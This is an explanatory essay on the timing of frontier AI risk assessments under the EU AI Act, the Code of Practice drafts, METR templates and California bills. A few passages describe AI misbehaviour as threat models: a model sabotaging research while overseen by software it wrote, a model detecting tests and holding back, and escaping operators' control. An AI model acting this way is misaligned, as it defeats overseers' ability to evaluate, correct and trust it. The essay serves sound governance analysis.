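# When to assess the risks of a frontier AI model: during its development or once it is finished

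## How a frontier model is developed and when its risks can be assessed

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The companies that train these models (developers, or "providers" in EU law) assess each one's potential to cause large-scale harm, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon or break into a power grid, or by escaping its operators' control. The EU's AI Act calls the risk of such harm "systemic risk". The Act currently places a model in the systemic-risk category if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps), according to the Georgetown University think tank CSET (2025).

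In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice to help developers comply with the Act. Independent experts wrote its safety rules, available online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, assuming that the rules would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

Most people in this field agree that developers should assess their models, but they disagree about when. A frontier model takes months to build and changes throughout, so an assessment in the second month covers a rather different system from one in the tenth, even if the model's name stays the same.

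### From a plan to a product

The developer first plans how large the model will be, what data it will be trained on, and how much computing power it will use. Before the model exists, the developer has its earlier models and, usually, small trial models that engineers train to see how performance changes with size. From the trials they derive scaling laws, which are systematic relationships between an input, such as computing power, and performance. They can extrapolate from these laws, inspect the training data for signs of tampering, and study comparable models already on the market. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, an April 2025 template from a non-profit that tests AI models, includes a document for this stage. The developer uses it to argue, from scaling laws and earlier evaluations, that a stated amount of further scaling will not take the model past a risk threshold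 for which its security isn't ready.

The next step is pre-training, the first and usually the longest training stage, in which the model learns to predict large amounts of data. Engineers save copies of the model during this stage, called checkpoints, which evaluators can test while training continues. Raw checkpoints are hard to test well, though. They tend to continue a piece of text instead of following an instruction, so a poor score may show only that developers have not yet trained the model to answer questions.

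Some developers nevertheless test at this stage. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve developers' published policies, Microsoft screens models first during pre-training, again when pre-training ends, and again before deployment. Meta runs its initial evaluations on what it calls a first checkpoint.

Post-training then turns the raw model into an assistant that answers requests, or an agent that works through long tasks with tools such as a web browser. More informative tests now become practical. Specialists can attack the model over many turns, and experimenters can run uplift studies, which compare what people achieve with and without the model's help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international team of researchers, found that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial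 training, though extra computing power in pre-training still helps. If that trend holds, a test on a pre-training checkpoint will miss more of the final model's ability than it would have a few years ago.

Evaluators can partly remedy this through elicitation, which means using prompting, tools or extra training to draw out a model's full ability in a test. A model that refuses a dangerous question may still be able to answer it, so evaluators often test a version without refusal training. They may also fine-tune the model on the task being tested, or give it more computing time per answer. For a raw checkpoint, elicitation means adding a quick, rough version of the post-training it has yet to receive. It is hard to tell from the resulting score how close it is to what the finished model would score. Even for models about to launch, OpenAI's policy, as quoted by METR, treats any one-time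 elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

Developers build safeguards partly during post-training and partly around the model. They train it to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, check the identity of users who want sensitive functions, and guard the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) against theft. The model now exists in two versions, with and without safeguards, and testers can measure the difference by trying to get past the safeguards. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* described developers layering safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring so that one failure does less damage, but nobody can fully test the monitoring of users until people are using the model.

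A model's first users are often the developer's own staff, who may use it to write code, run experiments or help train the next model. This is called internal deployment. The model now has access to company systems, and staff can observe it in real work as well as in tests. METR's template suggests surveying employees about their productivity and tracking what share of the company's code AI writes. It also describes how internal deployment could cause harm with no customer involved. In this scenario, a model automates much of the company's research, staff supervise it with software that the model largely wrote, and the model sabotages their work.

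At release, the model becomes a product with known users, tools and terms of access, and assessors can examine all of these together. Under the final Code, developers carry out a full assessment at least before they place a model on the EU market. After that, they continue to train it, connect it to new tools or let it use more computing power on each answer, and users discover abilities that the tests missed. METR notes that Microsoft repeats its screening at least every six months to catch such gains in capability.

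### Why "before development finishes" is ambiguous

In practice, there is no clear line between developing a frontier model and using it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines development as designing, training, fine-tuning and applying safeguards to a system, and deployment as releasing it to certain users or applying it to certain real-world tasks. A model can meet both definitions at the same time if, for example, one team uses last week's checkpoint to debug software while another team trains it further.

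The final Code doesn't define an end point for development either. Its opening principles, in the Future of Life Institute copy, refer to "development that occurs before and after a model has been placed on the market". Its glossary adds that one model may have many versions, with different tools, fine-tuning or safeguards, and that "model" generally covers all the versions that together give rise to the risk. Someone who asks for a report "before development finishes" might therefore mean before pre-training ends, before staff start relying on the model, or before the first customer gets access, and these dates can be months apart. It is reasonable to call a model finished when the version meant for release has gone through post-training and has its safeguards in place, though the developer will probably alter it again.

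Rules and company policies have begun to treat internal use as a separate point for assessing risk. OpenAI's policy covers significant agents used only by its own staff if they substantially raise the frontier of capability. If its forecasts indicate severe risk before release, the company says it will assess a checkpoint chosen during development. California's frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53, requires large developers to publish assessment summaries by the day they deploy a new model. According to METR, they must also send a state office a summary of risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they specify.

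### The documents

Three kinds of document with easily confused names come up throughout the European debate. The table's middle row shows a proposal the EU did not keep. In the second column, "notification" means the developer's notice to the European Commission that a model meets or will meet the systemic-risk condition.

| Document | When it is due | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Under the final Code, within four weeks of notification and at least two weeks before release | All the developer's frontier models: risk thresholds, points at which to test, safeguards for each threshold |
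| Model-specific adequacy assessment | Under the Code's third draft, four weeks after notification | One model during development: forecasts, early findings, plans |
| Model Report | Under the final Code, by the time of release, with later updates | One model around its release: test results, safeguards, the case for going ahead |

The framework is a standing set of rules and contains little about any one model. Developers set their risk thresholds in it ahead of time. CSET regards this as critical because a company that has written down how much risk it will tolerate cannot quietly change the limit when a launch is near.

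In the Model Report, the developer justifies its view that the risks are acceptable and lists the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The report includes the results of all relevant evaluations, with random samples of the model's inputs and outputs so that outsiders can interpret the scores. The developer sends the EU's AI Office an updated report on each of its most capable models on the market at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed or another exception applies.

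The early report would have come in between. METR based its template mainly on the third draft, and the template lists six contents for this report:

- the techniques and assets used to build the model;
- the risks identified so far;
- any available forecasts of the capabilities and risk levels it will reach;
- whatever risk analysis already exists;
- plans for the remaining analysis and safeguards;
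- risks that could arise during development itself.

The final text of the Code no longer includes the requirement, but the idea persists. When METR (2025) revised its template in November, it gave "internal use risk reports" their own heading next to the Model Report.

A safety case can accompany any of these documents. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated step. Buhl and colleagues stress that the developer has to argue from the evidence to an outcome, so a checklist of good practices doesn't qualify, and that readers start by assuming the system is unsafe. In some industries, engineers write the first version before they build anything and revise it throughout the system's life.

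### Forecasting, measuring and judging

"Assessing a model's risks" can mean three different acts, and a good deal of the argument about timing comes from running them together.

Suppose a developer worries that its next model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. (The numbers here are invented.) During planning, before the model exists, the developer's staff forecast a 30% chance that it will reach the company's danger threshold within nine months. Four months later, evaluators measure what a checkpoint can do by giving it questions about laboratory procedures, and it gets 55% right. The result holds for that checkpoint with that amount of elicitation. Shortly before launch, managers judge whether refusal training, filters and identity checks are adequate to keep the danger low enough. They can't decide this from test scores alone, because the answer also depends on who will have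 access and how much risk the company accepts.

Forecasts, measurements and judgements can each fail separately. A forecast fails when a trend breaks. A measurement fails when evaluators elicit too little of the model's capability, or when the model detects that it is being tested and holds back. The final Code tells developers to prepare for such behaviour. A judgement can fail even when the measurements are perfect, if an attacker finds a way around the filters after launch. Developers who follow the Code therefore add a safety margin, which the Future of Life Institute text links to weak elicitation, mitigations that stop working and capability gains after the assessment.

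Some judgements about adequacy are made before a model is finished, and some forecasts are made after launch. During training, a company has to judge whether it protects the model's weights well enough to continue. G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, has said it must pause further capability development if it cannot reach the necessary level of security, according to METR. After launch, a Model Report describes how the developer plans to develop the model over the following six months and how future versions may differ.

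Still, the name "adequacy assessment" was too strong for an early report. Judging by the six contents in METR's template, most of it would have been forecasts, plans and whatever findings were available. At that point, a developer could have judged mainly the risks of the development phase.

### What is at stake in the timing

An early assessment can change how a model is developed. Before pre-training starts, a developer can remove hazardous biology from the training data, choose a smaller model, or strengthen its security while there are no weights to steal. By launch, most of these changes are expensive or impossible. The developer can still withhold the model, restrict who uses it, or add filters, but it can't undo an earlier theft of the weights or the effects of months of internal use. However, the developer knows least about the model at the planning stage, so an early assessment rests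 on less evidence than a late one and could turn out badly wrong.

There are three positions on when to assess a frontier model's risks. Some want developers to report on each model during development. The third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice, which the European Commission (2025) opened for comment until 30 March 2025, would have required this. Others would wait for the finished model. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, warns that the early report would give a "premature, incomplete, and misleading picture". A third group doubts that any single deadline is enough and would have developers assess the model repeatedly, with light tests at set points and a full assessment before the largest decisions.

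## The European proposal for an early report and what replaced it

The third draft's early report drew on two articles of the AI Act. One makes developers responsible for risks that arise while they build a model, and the other requires them to tell the Commission about the model soon after they know how large it will be. Neither article sets a date for a risk report, so the Code's drafters had to choose the date themselves. Between March and July 2025, they moved it from the middle of training to the day of release.

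### What the AI Act requires, and when

Article 55 of the Act places extra duties on developers of models in the systemic-risk category. They must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model and its infrastructure secure. The duty to assess and mitigate covers risks from the model's development as well as from its release and use. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) adopts the same scope in one of the Code's four objectives. The article therefore covers the risk that someone steals the weights during training, or that the model damages the company's own systems, even if no customer has ever used the model.

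Recital 114, one of the explanatory passages at the front of the Act, calls for evaluations, in particular before a model's first release, and for appropriate measures along its whole lifecycle. Under Recital 97, however, the obligations on developers of general-purpose models should apply once the models are on the market. They should not apply to a model that a company uses purely for internal processes, if those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights.

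Lawyers can reconcile these passages in at least two ways. On a narrow reading, a developer that releases a model must show that it also dealt with the risks that arose during development, but it has no duty to regulators until release. On a broad reading, the duty applies during development, because nobody can mitigate the theft of a model's weights after it has happened. Recital 97 doesn't settle which reading is correct, because a recital helps courts interpret an article but can't override it. A mandatory report in the middle of training is much easier to defend on the broad reading.

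Article 52 requires a developer to notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most, once its model meets the condition for the systemic-risk category or once "it becomes known that it will be met". In practice, the condition is usually the threshold of 10^25 operations. Recital 112 justifies the second trigger by noting that developers plan training on this scale and reserve computing power in advance, so they can know before training ends that a model will cross the threshold.

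A notification contains much less than a risk assessment. The developer supplies the information that shows the condition is met, and may argue that this particular model is, exceptionally, not a systemic risk. The Commission learns that a very large model is coming and roughly how much computing power it will take, but not necessarily what capabilities the developer expects or how it plans to assess them.

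### Three drafts in four months

The Act left the detail to a code of practice, due by 2 May 2025. The experts who wrote it worked in four groups. Matthias Samwald chaired the group on risk assessment, Yoshua Bengio the one on technical safeguards, and Marietje Schaake the one on governance.

The first draft came out on 14 November 2024, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024). Its authors called it a foundation for further refinement and warned that they might add, remove or modify measures. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) followed on 19 December with a similar warning. Its authors wrote that readers shouldn't take even text unchanged from the first draft as permanent, since that text might still be awaiting revision.

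The first two drafts drew 354 and 336 written submissions. In the third draft, dated 11 March 2025, the chairs refined the commitments and measures but kept the Code's objectives, including the one on risks from development. They left out performance indicators and sharpened the reporting commitments instead. The draft had 18 commitments, 16 of which applied only to developers of systemic-risk models.

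Four of those commitments determined when developers would assess and report:

- Under Commitment II.2, they would assess risks at appropriate points along the model's lifecycle, "in particular before making the model available on the market", and would start during development.
- Under Commitment II.8, they would write a Model Report for each model they made available on the market.
- Commitment II.9 dealt with adequacy assessments. Its headline text mentions only the adequacy of the developer's framework, and the early report on an individual model was in one of the detailed measures below it, Measure II.9.2.
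- Under Commitment II.14, they would notify the AI Office of models that met the systemic-risk condition, and would explain their compliance in documents or interviews if the Office asked.

A reader who looked only at the list of commitments could easily have missed the early report, because the chairs published the measures in separate documents.

Under Commitment II.5, a developer assessing a model during development would compare its risk analysis with limits it had set in advance, and use the comparison to decide whether to continue development as well as whether to release the model. The early report would have given the AI Office some information about that decision while the developer could still change it.

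### Measure II.9.2

Under Measure II.9.2, a developer would have submitted the model-specific adequacy assessment four weeks after notification. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* points out that the submission would usually have come before training ended, and before the post-training and evaluations that give a clearer view of a model's risks. The paper recommends deleting the measure.

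METR's template shows what compliance might have looked like, though METR wrote it as an example for a company and its wording may differ from the draft's. METR lists two of the six contents as "available" forecasts and "available" results of risk analysis, so a developer would have had to provide these only to the extent that they existed. A company that had made no forecast for its new model and had tested no checkpoint could have left both parts nearly empty, but it would still have had to provide the other four.

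The part on risks during development would have required the most assessment. If such a risk was significant, the developer would have had to assess it as well as describe it. Later updates would also have concentrated on this phase, especially on the automation of AI research and the security of the model. Both matter long before release. For instance, if a half-trained model already speeds up the company's research, the company will finish the next model sooner than planned.

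The template exempts "safely derived models". These are models that a developer makes through minor changes to one it has already assessed, where the original reasons for thinking the risk acceptable clearly still apply. The developer would give each assessment to its management body or another suitable independent body within five business days of finishing it.

#### When the developer would have updated it

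A report written this early goes out of date quickly. In METR's template, the developer updates it on reaching a defined milestone, "if" four conditions are met:

1. significant systemic risks arise during development;
2. the information in the report has changed materially;
3. the developer has completed no assessment in the past 12 weeks;
4. the model isn't yet on the market.

METR doesn't put "and" or "or" between the conditions, so it is unclear whether a developer must update the report when any one of them is met or only when all are. Nobody can have intended one condition to be enough, because every model in training meets the fourth. The developer would then have to update the report at every milestone, and the first three conditions would be redundant.

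If all four conditions must hold, the 12 weeks are a minimum gap between reports. This is the most natural reading of a list under a single "if", and it would have reduced paperwork. But it is awkward for an early-warning measure, because a developer that discovered a serious danger five weeks after its last report wouldn't have had to update it.

Another, mixed reading is that the fourth condition limits the rule to unreleased models and any one of the other three triggers an update. The developer would report a new danger at the next milestone and, even without one, would update the report at the first milestone after 12 weeks. This reading fits the rule's purpose best, but little in the layout of the list supports it.

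The milestones matter on any of these readings because they determine when the developer checks the conditions. METR's options include the end of pre-training, the start and end of each round of fine-tuning, and the point at which new internal teams get access. It recommends checking at every doubling of effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in training methods, and before the developer uses the model to run significant internal operations.

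### A worked timetable

Suppose pre-training lasts 120 days and uses computing power at a steady rate, and the developer knows on day 0 that the model will cross the threshold. The developer would have had to notify the Commission by day 14, and the early report would have been due 28 days later, on day 42. By then the developer would have done 35% of pre-training (42 of 120 days) and no post-training.

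The date depends on when the developer knows that the model will pass 10^25 operations. The table adds a developer that settles its plans 60 days before training starts, and one that doesn't know until the model passes the threshold. The last case assumes a run of 5 × 10^25 operations in total, which passes the threshold a fifth of the way through, on day 24.

| When the developer knows | Latest notification | Latest early report | Pre-training done by then |
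|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days before training starts | 46 days before training | 18 days before training | None |
| Day 0 | Day 14 | Day 42 | 35% |
| Day 24, as the model passes the threshold | Day 38 | Day 66 | 55% |

The developer that plans furthest ahead would have had the least to report, and in the first row there is no checkpoint to test. This was a weakness in the measure because the drafters had tied the report to the date on which a company knew how much computing power it would use, which has little to do with when evidence about the model becomes available. A deadline at a fixed share of pre-training, or at the first checkpoint that passed some test of usefulness, would have produced more comparable reports, though developers would have found such a date easier to manipulate.

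Depending on how one reads the conditions for updates, the AI Office would have had either one early report on the model or a series of reports that could have made up for a thin first one. In the middle row, if the developer counts doublings of compute back from the end of the run, they fall on days 15, 30, 60 and 120. The first report is due on day 42, and 12 weeks later is day 126, after the run has ended. So if all four conditions must hold, the developer owes no update during pre-training, whatever it finds on day 60 or day 120. On the mixed reading, it would report a significant new risk on day 60, halfway through the run.

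### What the final Code kept, moved and dropped

The final Code appeared on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the Act's deadline, with a much shorter safety chapter. The early report was one of several commitments that had been cut. Inside Global Tech's *AI Office Publishes Final Version of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists others, including one for larger companies to share their best evaluation methods and one to advance research on stronger security.

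The four-week deadline remains, but it now applies to the safety framework. The developer gives the AI Office access to the framework within five business days of confirming it, which in the worked example would be by about day 49. The Office could learn quite a lot this way about a company new to the field. An established developer may already have a framework on file, in which case the Office might learn very little about the new model.

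Some of the early report's contents moved into that framework and others into the Model Report.

| Content of the early report | Where it went in the final Code | When the AI Office receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Techniques and assets used | Model Report | By release |
| Risks identified | Model Report | By release |
| Capability forecasts | Framework, as estimates of when the company's models will pass the highest risk tier they have reached so far | With the framework |
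| Risk analysis so far | Lighter evaluations during development, then the Model Report | By release |
| Planned analysis and safeguards | Framework, in general terms for all models | With the framework |
| Risks during development | A continuing duty to assess and mitigate, with no separate report | By release, or earlier after a serious incident |

The forecasts changed in content as well as location. Under the third draft, a developer would have said which risk tiers it expected a particular model to reach. Under the final Code, it estimates when any of its models will exceed the highest tier its existing models have reached. It may give the estimate as a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain its assumptions. An official could learn from the estimate that a company expects one of its models to pass that tier next spring, for example, but may not be able to tell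 whether the model now in training will do so.

#### Trigger points

The principle of assessing models during development remained. The preamble to the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) describes evaluations as "integral along the entire model lifecycle". Under Measure 1.2, developers run lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, at what the Code calls trigger points. They may define these points by time, training compute, stage of development, who has access to the model, how much computing power it uses per answer, or what tools it can operate. The lighter evaluations don't have to meet the Code's standards of rigour for a full assessment.

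Each developer chooses its own trigger points and describes and justifies them in its framework. If a light test finds something worrying, the developer must look more broadly or deeply, which can mean running the full process. In that process, the developer identifies the risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and starts again. In the full assessment before release, it can reuse earlier work that is still appropriate.

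So a developer that follows the final Code may well test its model more often during training than Measure II.9.2 would have required. But under the final Code, results from a trigger point stay inside the company unless they feed into a later report or the AI Office asks for them. The Future of Life Institute notes in its *Overview of the Code of Practice* that developers must keep detailed records of their safety work for at least ten years, so officials can reconstruct what a company knew and when. Officials would normally do this after the model's release.

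The main exception is serious incidents, which developers must report on short deadlines, such as two days for harm to critical infrastructure. METR's template, which follows the third draft, allows five days for the theft of model weights. Incident reporting also applies during development, but only after something has gone wrong.

#### The Model Report and its "interim" version

The final Code does provide for an interim report, but around the time of release rather than early in development. To keep paperwork from delaying a launch, the Code lets a developer deliver its full Model Report up to 15 business days late. The AI Office must consider the developer to be acting in good faith, and the developer must promptly send a shorter interim version with its reasons for going ahead.

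Suppose the model in the worked example is released on day 210. Under the third draft, the AI Office would have received a report on the model by day 42, then the Model Report around day 210. Under the final Code, the Office receives the Model Report by day 210, or an interim version by then and the full report about three weeks later. Its first routine account of the model's risks therefore arrives 168 days later than under the third draft.

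If a company keeps a model to itself, the delay could be indefinite. Both the third draft and the final Code tie the Model Report to the model's release on the EU market. The early report was the only routine document on an individual model that didn't depend on release. Without it, a developer could train a very capable model, use it for a year to automate its own research, and never write a Model Report on it. The gap is narrower if the company later releases the model, because the Model Report must then describe how the model has been used, including in building or overseeing other models. It is doubtful that EU law could have closed the gap entirely, given Recital 97's exemption for purely internal processes.

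### Why the drafters changed course

The chairs explained their choices only in general terms. In the statement that accompanies the final chapter in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, they refer to "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints. These reasons could apply to most of what they cut, so any explanation of why they cut this measure is partly guesswork.

The most obvious possible reason for the removal is simplification. The chairs had already admitted in the third draft that the text was less clear than they wanted, and one of their drafting principles was that no measure should impose an excessive burden for its purpose. They were trying to shorten the text, and this document was easy to remove because it overlapped with both the framework and the Model Report.

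Industry pressure probably played a part. *Key Considerations* asked the drafters to delete Measure II.9.2 and move the "appropriate portions" into the framework and the Model Report, and the final Code is arranged almost exactly that way. Still, the paper may not have caused the change, since the drafters had hundreds of submissions and might have reached the same arrangement on their own.

The legal constraints may have mattered more than either. If the narrow reading of the Act is right, a developer has no obligations under Article 55 until release, and a code meant to help companies comply with the Act would have had a weak legal basis for requesting a report months earlier. However, the final Code still contains duties that apply during development, including the trigger points and the framework deadline. The drafters evidently thought they could ask developers to test during training,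 but they may have been less sure that they could ask for the results.

### Guidelines, enforcement and revision

In guidelines on the general-purpose rules published later in July 2025, the Commission treats a model's lifecycle as beginning with the main pre-training run and including the developer's later work on the model. It also expects the developer to estimate the total training compute before that run starts. If the estimate is above the threshold, the two-week notification period has already begun. The case in the last row of the first table should therefore be rare, and the Commission should generally learn of a model by the first weeks of pre-training.

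The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, then confirmed that the Code was adequate, according to the Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. Meta declined to sign in the summer of 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A company that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's obligations and show how it does so in some other way.

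The obligations took effect on 2 August 2025. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) explains that enforcement by the AI Office begins in 2026 for new models and in 2027 for those already on the market. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of new models, carry out its own evaluations and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

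These powers could partly replace the early report. An official who receives a notification could ask the developer for its trigger-point results and its forecasts for that model, which would cover much of what Measure II.9.2 would have required. But the official has to know what to ask for, and a company that takes the narrow view of the Act might reply that it does not have to answer before release. The third draft would have made the report routine, so officials would not have needed grounds for suspicion to obtain it.

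The drafters also left room to bring back the early report. The third draft's preamble describes the Code as a possible bridge to a harmonised European standard, which would offer a more permanent route to compliance. It also provides for regular reviews and updates as the technology and its risks change, although an update would bind only the companies that signed it. In the meantime, developers can write early reports voluntarily. The Code calls for a "state-of-the-art" framework, and METR's revised template quotes the Code's definition of that term as work "that goes beyond best practice". A company could reasonably cite this as a reason to report on its models during training, but the Code does not appear to require it to do so.

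## The case for waiting until the model can be tested

The most direct objection to the early report came from Microsoft, in a five-page paper that doesn't carry its name, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*. Microsoft's German subsidiary filed the paper in Germany's lobbying register and sent it to the economics ministry on 8 April 2025, according to Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025). The public comment period had closed nine days earlier, but national governments still had a say. In *Third draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), the European Commission had promised separate workshops for model developers and for member states' representatives on the AI Board.

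Microsoft has an obvious stake in the outcome. Its German subsidiary lobbies only on its own behalf and spent just over €1.66 million on lobbying in the year to June 2024, according to Lobbyregister's *Microsoft Deutschland GmbH* (2025). But Microsoft accepts that developers should apply their safety frameworks throughout development and respond if a significant risk appears during pre-training. METR found that Microsoft's own policy is to screen models at that stage. Microsoft opposes having to document a model for a regulator before there is much information to report.

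On this view, a developer should spend the early months protecting the model's weights, building good tests and running light checks. It should write a formal account of the model's risks only once evaluators can test something close to the version people will use. Microsoft gives four reasons: the evidence doesn't exist yet, other documents cover the same ground, the work would take staff away from more useful work, and the result would mislead its readers. These reasons need separate answers because some apply to any early report and others only to a badly designed one.

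### What a developer can know after six weeks

In the worked example above, the early report fell due on day 42, about a third of the way through pre-training. Evaluators that week would have only a raw checkpoint to test. They couldn't measure how well it refuses dangerous requests, because refusal training wouldn't have started. They would also have no basis for judging the safeguards adequate, since most of them wouldn't exist yet. It is hard to dispute Microsoft's claim that post-training and later evaluations give a much clearer view of the risks.

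However, the proposal called for forecasts and plans as well as results. A developer doesn't need a finished model to describe its testing plans, and can do so on day 42, when an official could still suggest a change. Microsoft describes the measure as a demand for "detailed information", but if METR's template reflects the draft accurately, the drafters asked for forecasts and risk analysis only where they existed.

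That reply weakens the case for the measure, because the less the measure demanded, the less the AI Office would have learned from it. Its defenders can't claim both that it was undemanding and that it would have given reliable warning of a dangerous model. How much warning it gave would have depended on how good the forecasts were and whether companies chose to make them.

Microsoft's argument is weakest on risks that arise during development. A report at release comes too late to prevent theft of the weights during training. Evidence about this risk is available early, because the people guarding the weights can describe how they do it. The same is true of risks from staff already using a checkpoint in their work. Microsoft answers that the framework commits the developer to adding safeguards if a significant risk appears. That may be enough to make a conscientious company act, but it doesn't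 let outsiders check at the time whether the company has acted.

Other developers had made almost the opposite case about timing. In the *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, a group of model developers called the duties during training too prescriptive, because the required milestones might not matter for a particular model. But they also called a separate check before deployment unnecessary for a developer that had already dealt with the risks in pre-training and training, and wrote that they couldn't see what was different about the later phase. Google's German subsidiary sent the paper to the digital ministry on 25 February 2025, according to Lobbyregister's *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025).

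If Microsoft is right about post-training, the difference is large, and regulators should keep the check before deployment even if they give up others. It is unclear whether Microsoft endorsed the joint paper, though some of its sentences appear almost word for word in Microsoft's own submissions. Following both papers would leave regulators with little oversight at either stage, which is a reason to judge the evidence argument on its merits rather than treat it as a settled industry view.

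### California's attempt to require a verdict before training

California legislators had already fought over a much stronger demand. In February 2024, State Senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047, which covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations (ten times the EU threshold) and models expected to perform about as well. The bill required developers to determine, before training such a model, whether they could make a "positive safety determination".

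To make one, the developer had to be able to reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one. Hazardous capabilities included helping someone to create a weapon that could cause mass casualties or to carry out a cyberattack on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage. The developer had to leave a margin for safety and allow for later modifications to the model. It would then certify its reasons to a new state body under penalty of perjury.

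A coalition of business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, objected that a developer can't test a model it hasn't trained. Supporters of open-source AI added that nobody can rule out what other people will later do to a model whose weights are public. These objections seem right for a frontier model, because even a very good forecaster would struggle to swear that the most capable model yet built won't come close to having a dangerous ability.

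But the bill would not have banned training without such a determination, though some critics wrote as if it would. A developer that couldn't make one could still have gone ahead if it first secured the model, made sure it could shut the model down, and wrote a safety protocol. It would have tested the model after training. The bill also let a developer make the determination by comparison, if the new model would perform worse on relevant benchmarks than one that clearly lacked hazardous capabilities. This route would have worked for a modest model but not for one expected to outperform all earlier ones, which was the case that worried legislators most.

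Legislators first amended the bill to make the determination an optional "limited duty exemption" and later removed it. They also replaced the criminal penalties for perjury with civil ones. Under the version they passed in August 2024, a developer still had duties before training, but it could meet all of them without knowing what the model would be able to do. It had to secure the model, be able to shut it down, and write down how it would test for serious harm. It had to assess the model later, before releasing it or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation.

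Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, mainly because it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of where people would use them. He argued that it could therefore miss dangerous smaller models and give the public a false sense of security. Legislators had already removed the determination before training, so the veto is weak evidence about when developers should assess risk. The amendments are better evidence because legislators, under pressure from critics, kept the early precautions but postponed the determination until after training.

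The EU drafters never asked for such a verdict. A company could have sent the AI Office its early report while admitting that it didn't know whether the model would be dangerous. The most damaging objection to the Californian determination therefore has less force against Measure II.9.2. For people who want to wait, the amended bill also contains a better date than Microsoft's. Microsoft would have the developer report when it places the model on the market, but the developer's staff may have relied on the model for months by then. Under the amended bill's date, the assessment would come before the first real use, inside or outside the company. Evaluators would still have a trained model to test, and most of the delay between first use and assessment would be avoided.

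### Whether the report would repeat other documents

Microsoft's complaint about duplication was partly about the draft as a whole. By its count, five of the sixteen commitments for systemic-risk models covered how developers should assess and mitigate risks, and four more added expectations about when and how to do it. It asked the drafters to merge several of these commitments and remove the early report. The joint paper had objected similarly to the second draft's assessments of whether a developer was following its own framework. The companies thought the framework and the Model Report should be enough for officials to judge compliance.

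The framework and the Model Report overlapped considerably with the early report in content, but they did not replace it because its main purpose was to provide information earlier. The framework may contain nothing about the model now in training, and the Model Report arrives only around release. Microsoft's request to move the useful parts of the measure into those two documents also suggests that they did not already contain everything in it.

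The duplication argument is stronger for a developer that releases frequent updates to one model. The developer's latest Model Report already describes its plans for developing the model over the next six months, so an early report on the next version might add very little. The argument is weak for a new model trained from scratch, especially one much larger than any the company has released.

A developer could avoid much of the remaining duplication by writing the early report as the first version of the Model Report and filling in the gaps as testing goes on. In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI before leaving in 2024, similarly suggested that companies should be able to comply with the Code as a whole largely by pointing to documents they already publish, such as system cards (technical reports released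 with new models), and privately supplying whatever is missing. This would save less effort during training, because the system card doesn't exist yet.

### The cost in skilled people

Few people know how to test whether a model could help design a pathogen or run a cyberattack. If they have to spend part of the spring writing about a checkpoint, they have less time to build the tests they will need for the finished model in the autumn. On this argument, an early report could make the later, more important assessment worse.

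Microsoft had made this case before the third draft appeared. In *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, which it sent to the economics ministry on 10 February 2025, it objected to reports on adherence and adequacy every six months, calling them "not risk-based" and warning that safety engineers and researchers would end up producing redundant documents. A week later, Google's subsidiary complained more broadly, in the *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* it sent to the finance ministry, that six-monthly reports would keep essential staff away from the company's core business. Only some of that business is safety work, and a regulator should worry much more about a report that delays a test for biological risk than about one that delays a new product feature.

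None of these papers estimates how many hours the reports would take. But Brundage thought that, under the second draft, a large company already taking reasonable steps on major risks would need at most one additional program manager, one lawyer and one engineer to comply with all the systemic-risk provisions. He excepted a target that tied the engineering hours spent on drawing out a model's abilities to 75% of those spent on the company's largest non-safety project. The third draft dropped such targets. If he was roughly right, one report among many duties would have added little work for a large developer.

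An early report can delay testing even if it takes up little of the evaluation team's total time. Suppose each report takes two specialists two weeks each, and the company trains three such models a year. That comes to 12 person-weeks, or about 1.3% of the time of a 20-person team whose members each work 45 weeks a year. But if only two people at the company can build its biological tests, and the report is due while they are building them, the tests will be delayed by two weeks. The company can hire a program manager to format the report, but probably can't hire a third specialist in time. A flexible deadline would solve most of this problem, as would limiting the report to material that staff have already produced for their own managers.

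The companies also proposed tying reports to changes in the model. Microsoft wanted updates after major shifts in a model's risk profile, and the joint paper called for evaluations after material changes instead of at fixed intervals. This rule is sensible for a model that has been on the market for a year and hardly changed. But it supports more reporting during training, because a model usually changes more in those months than at any later time.

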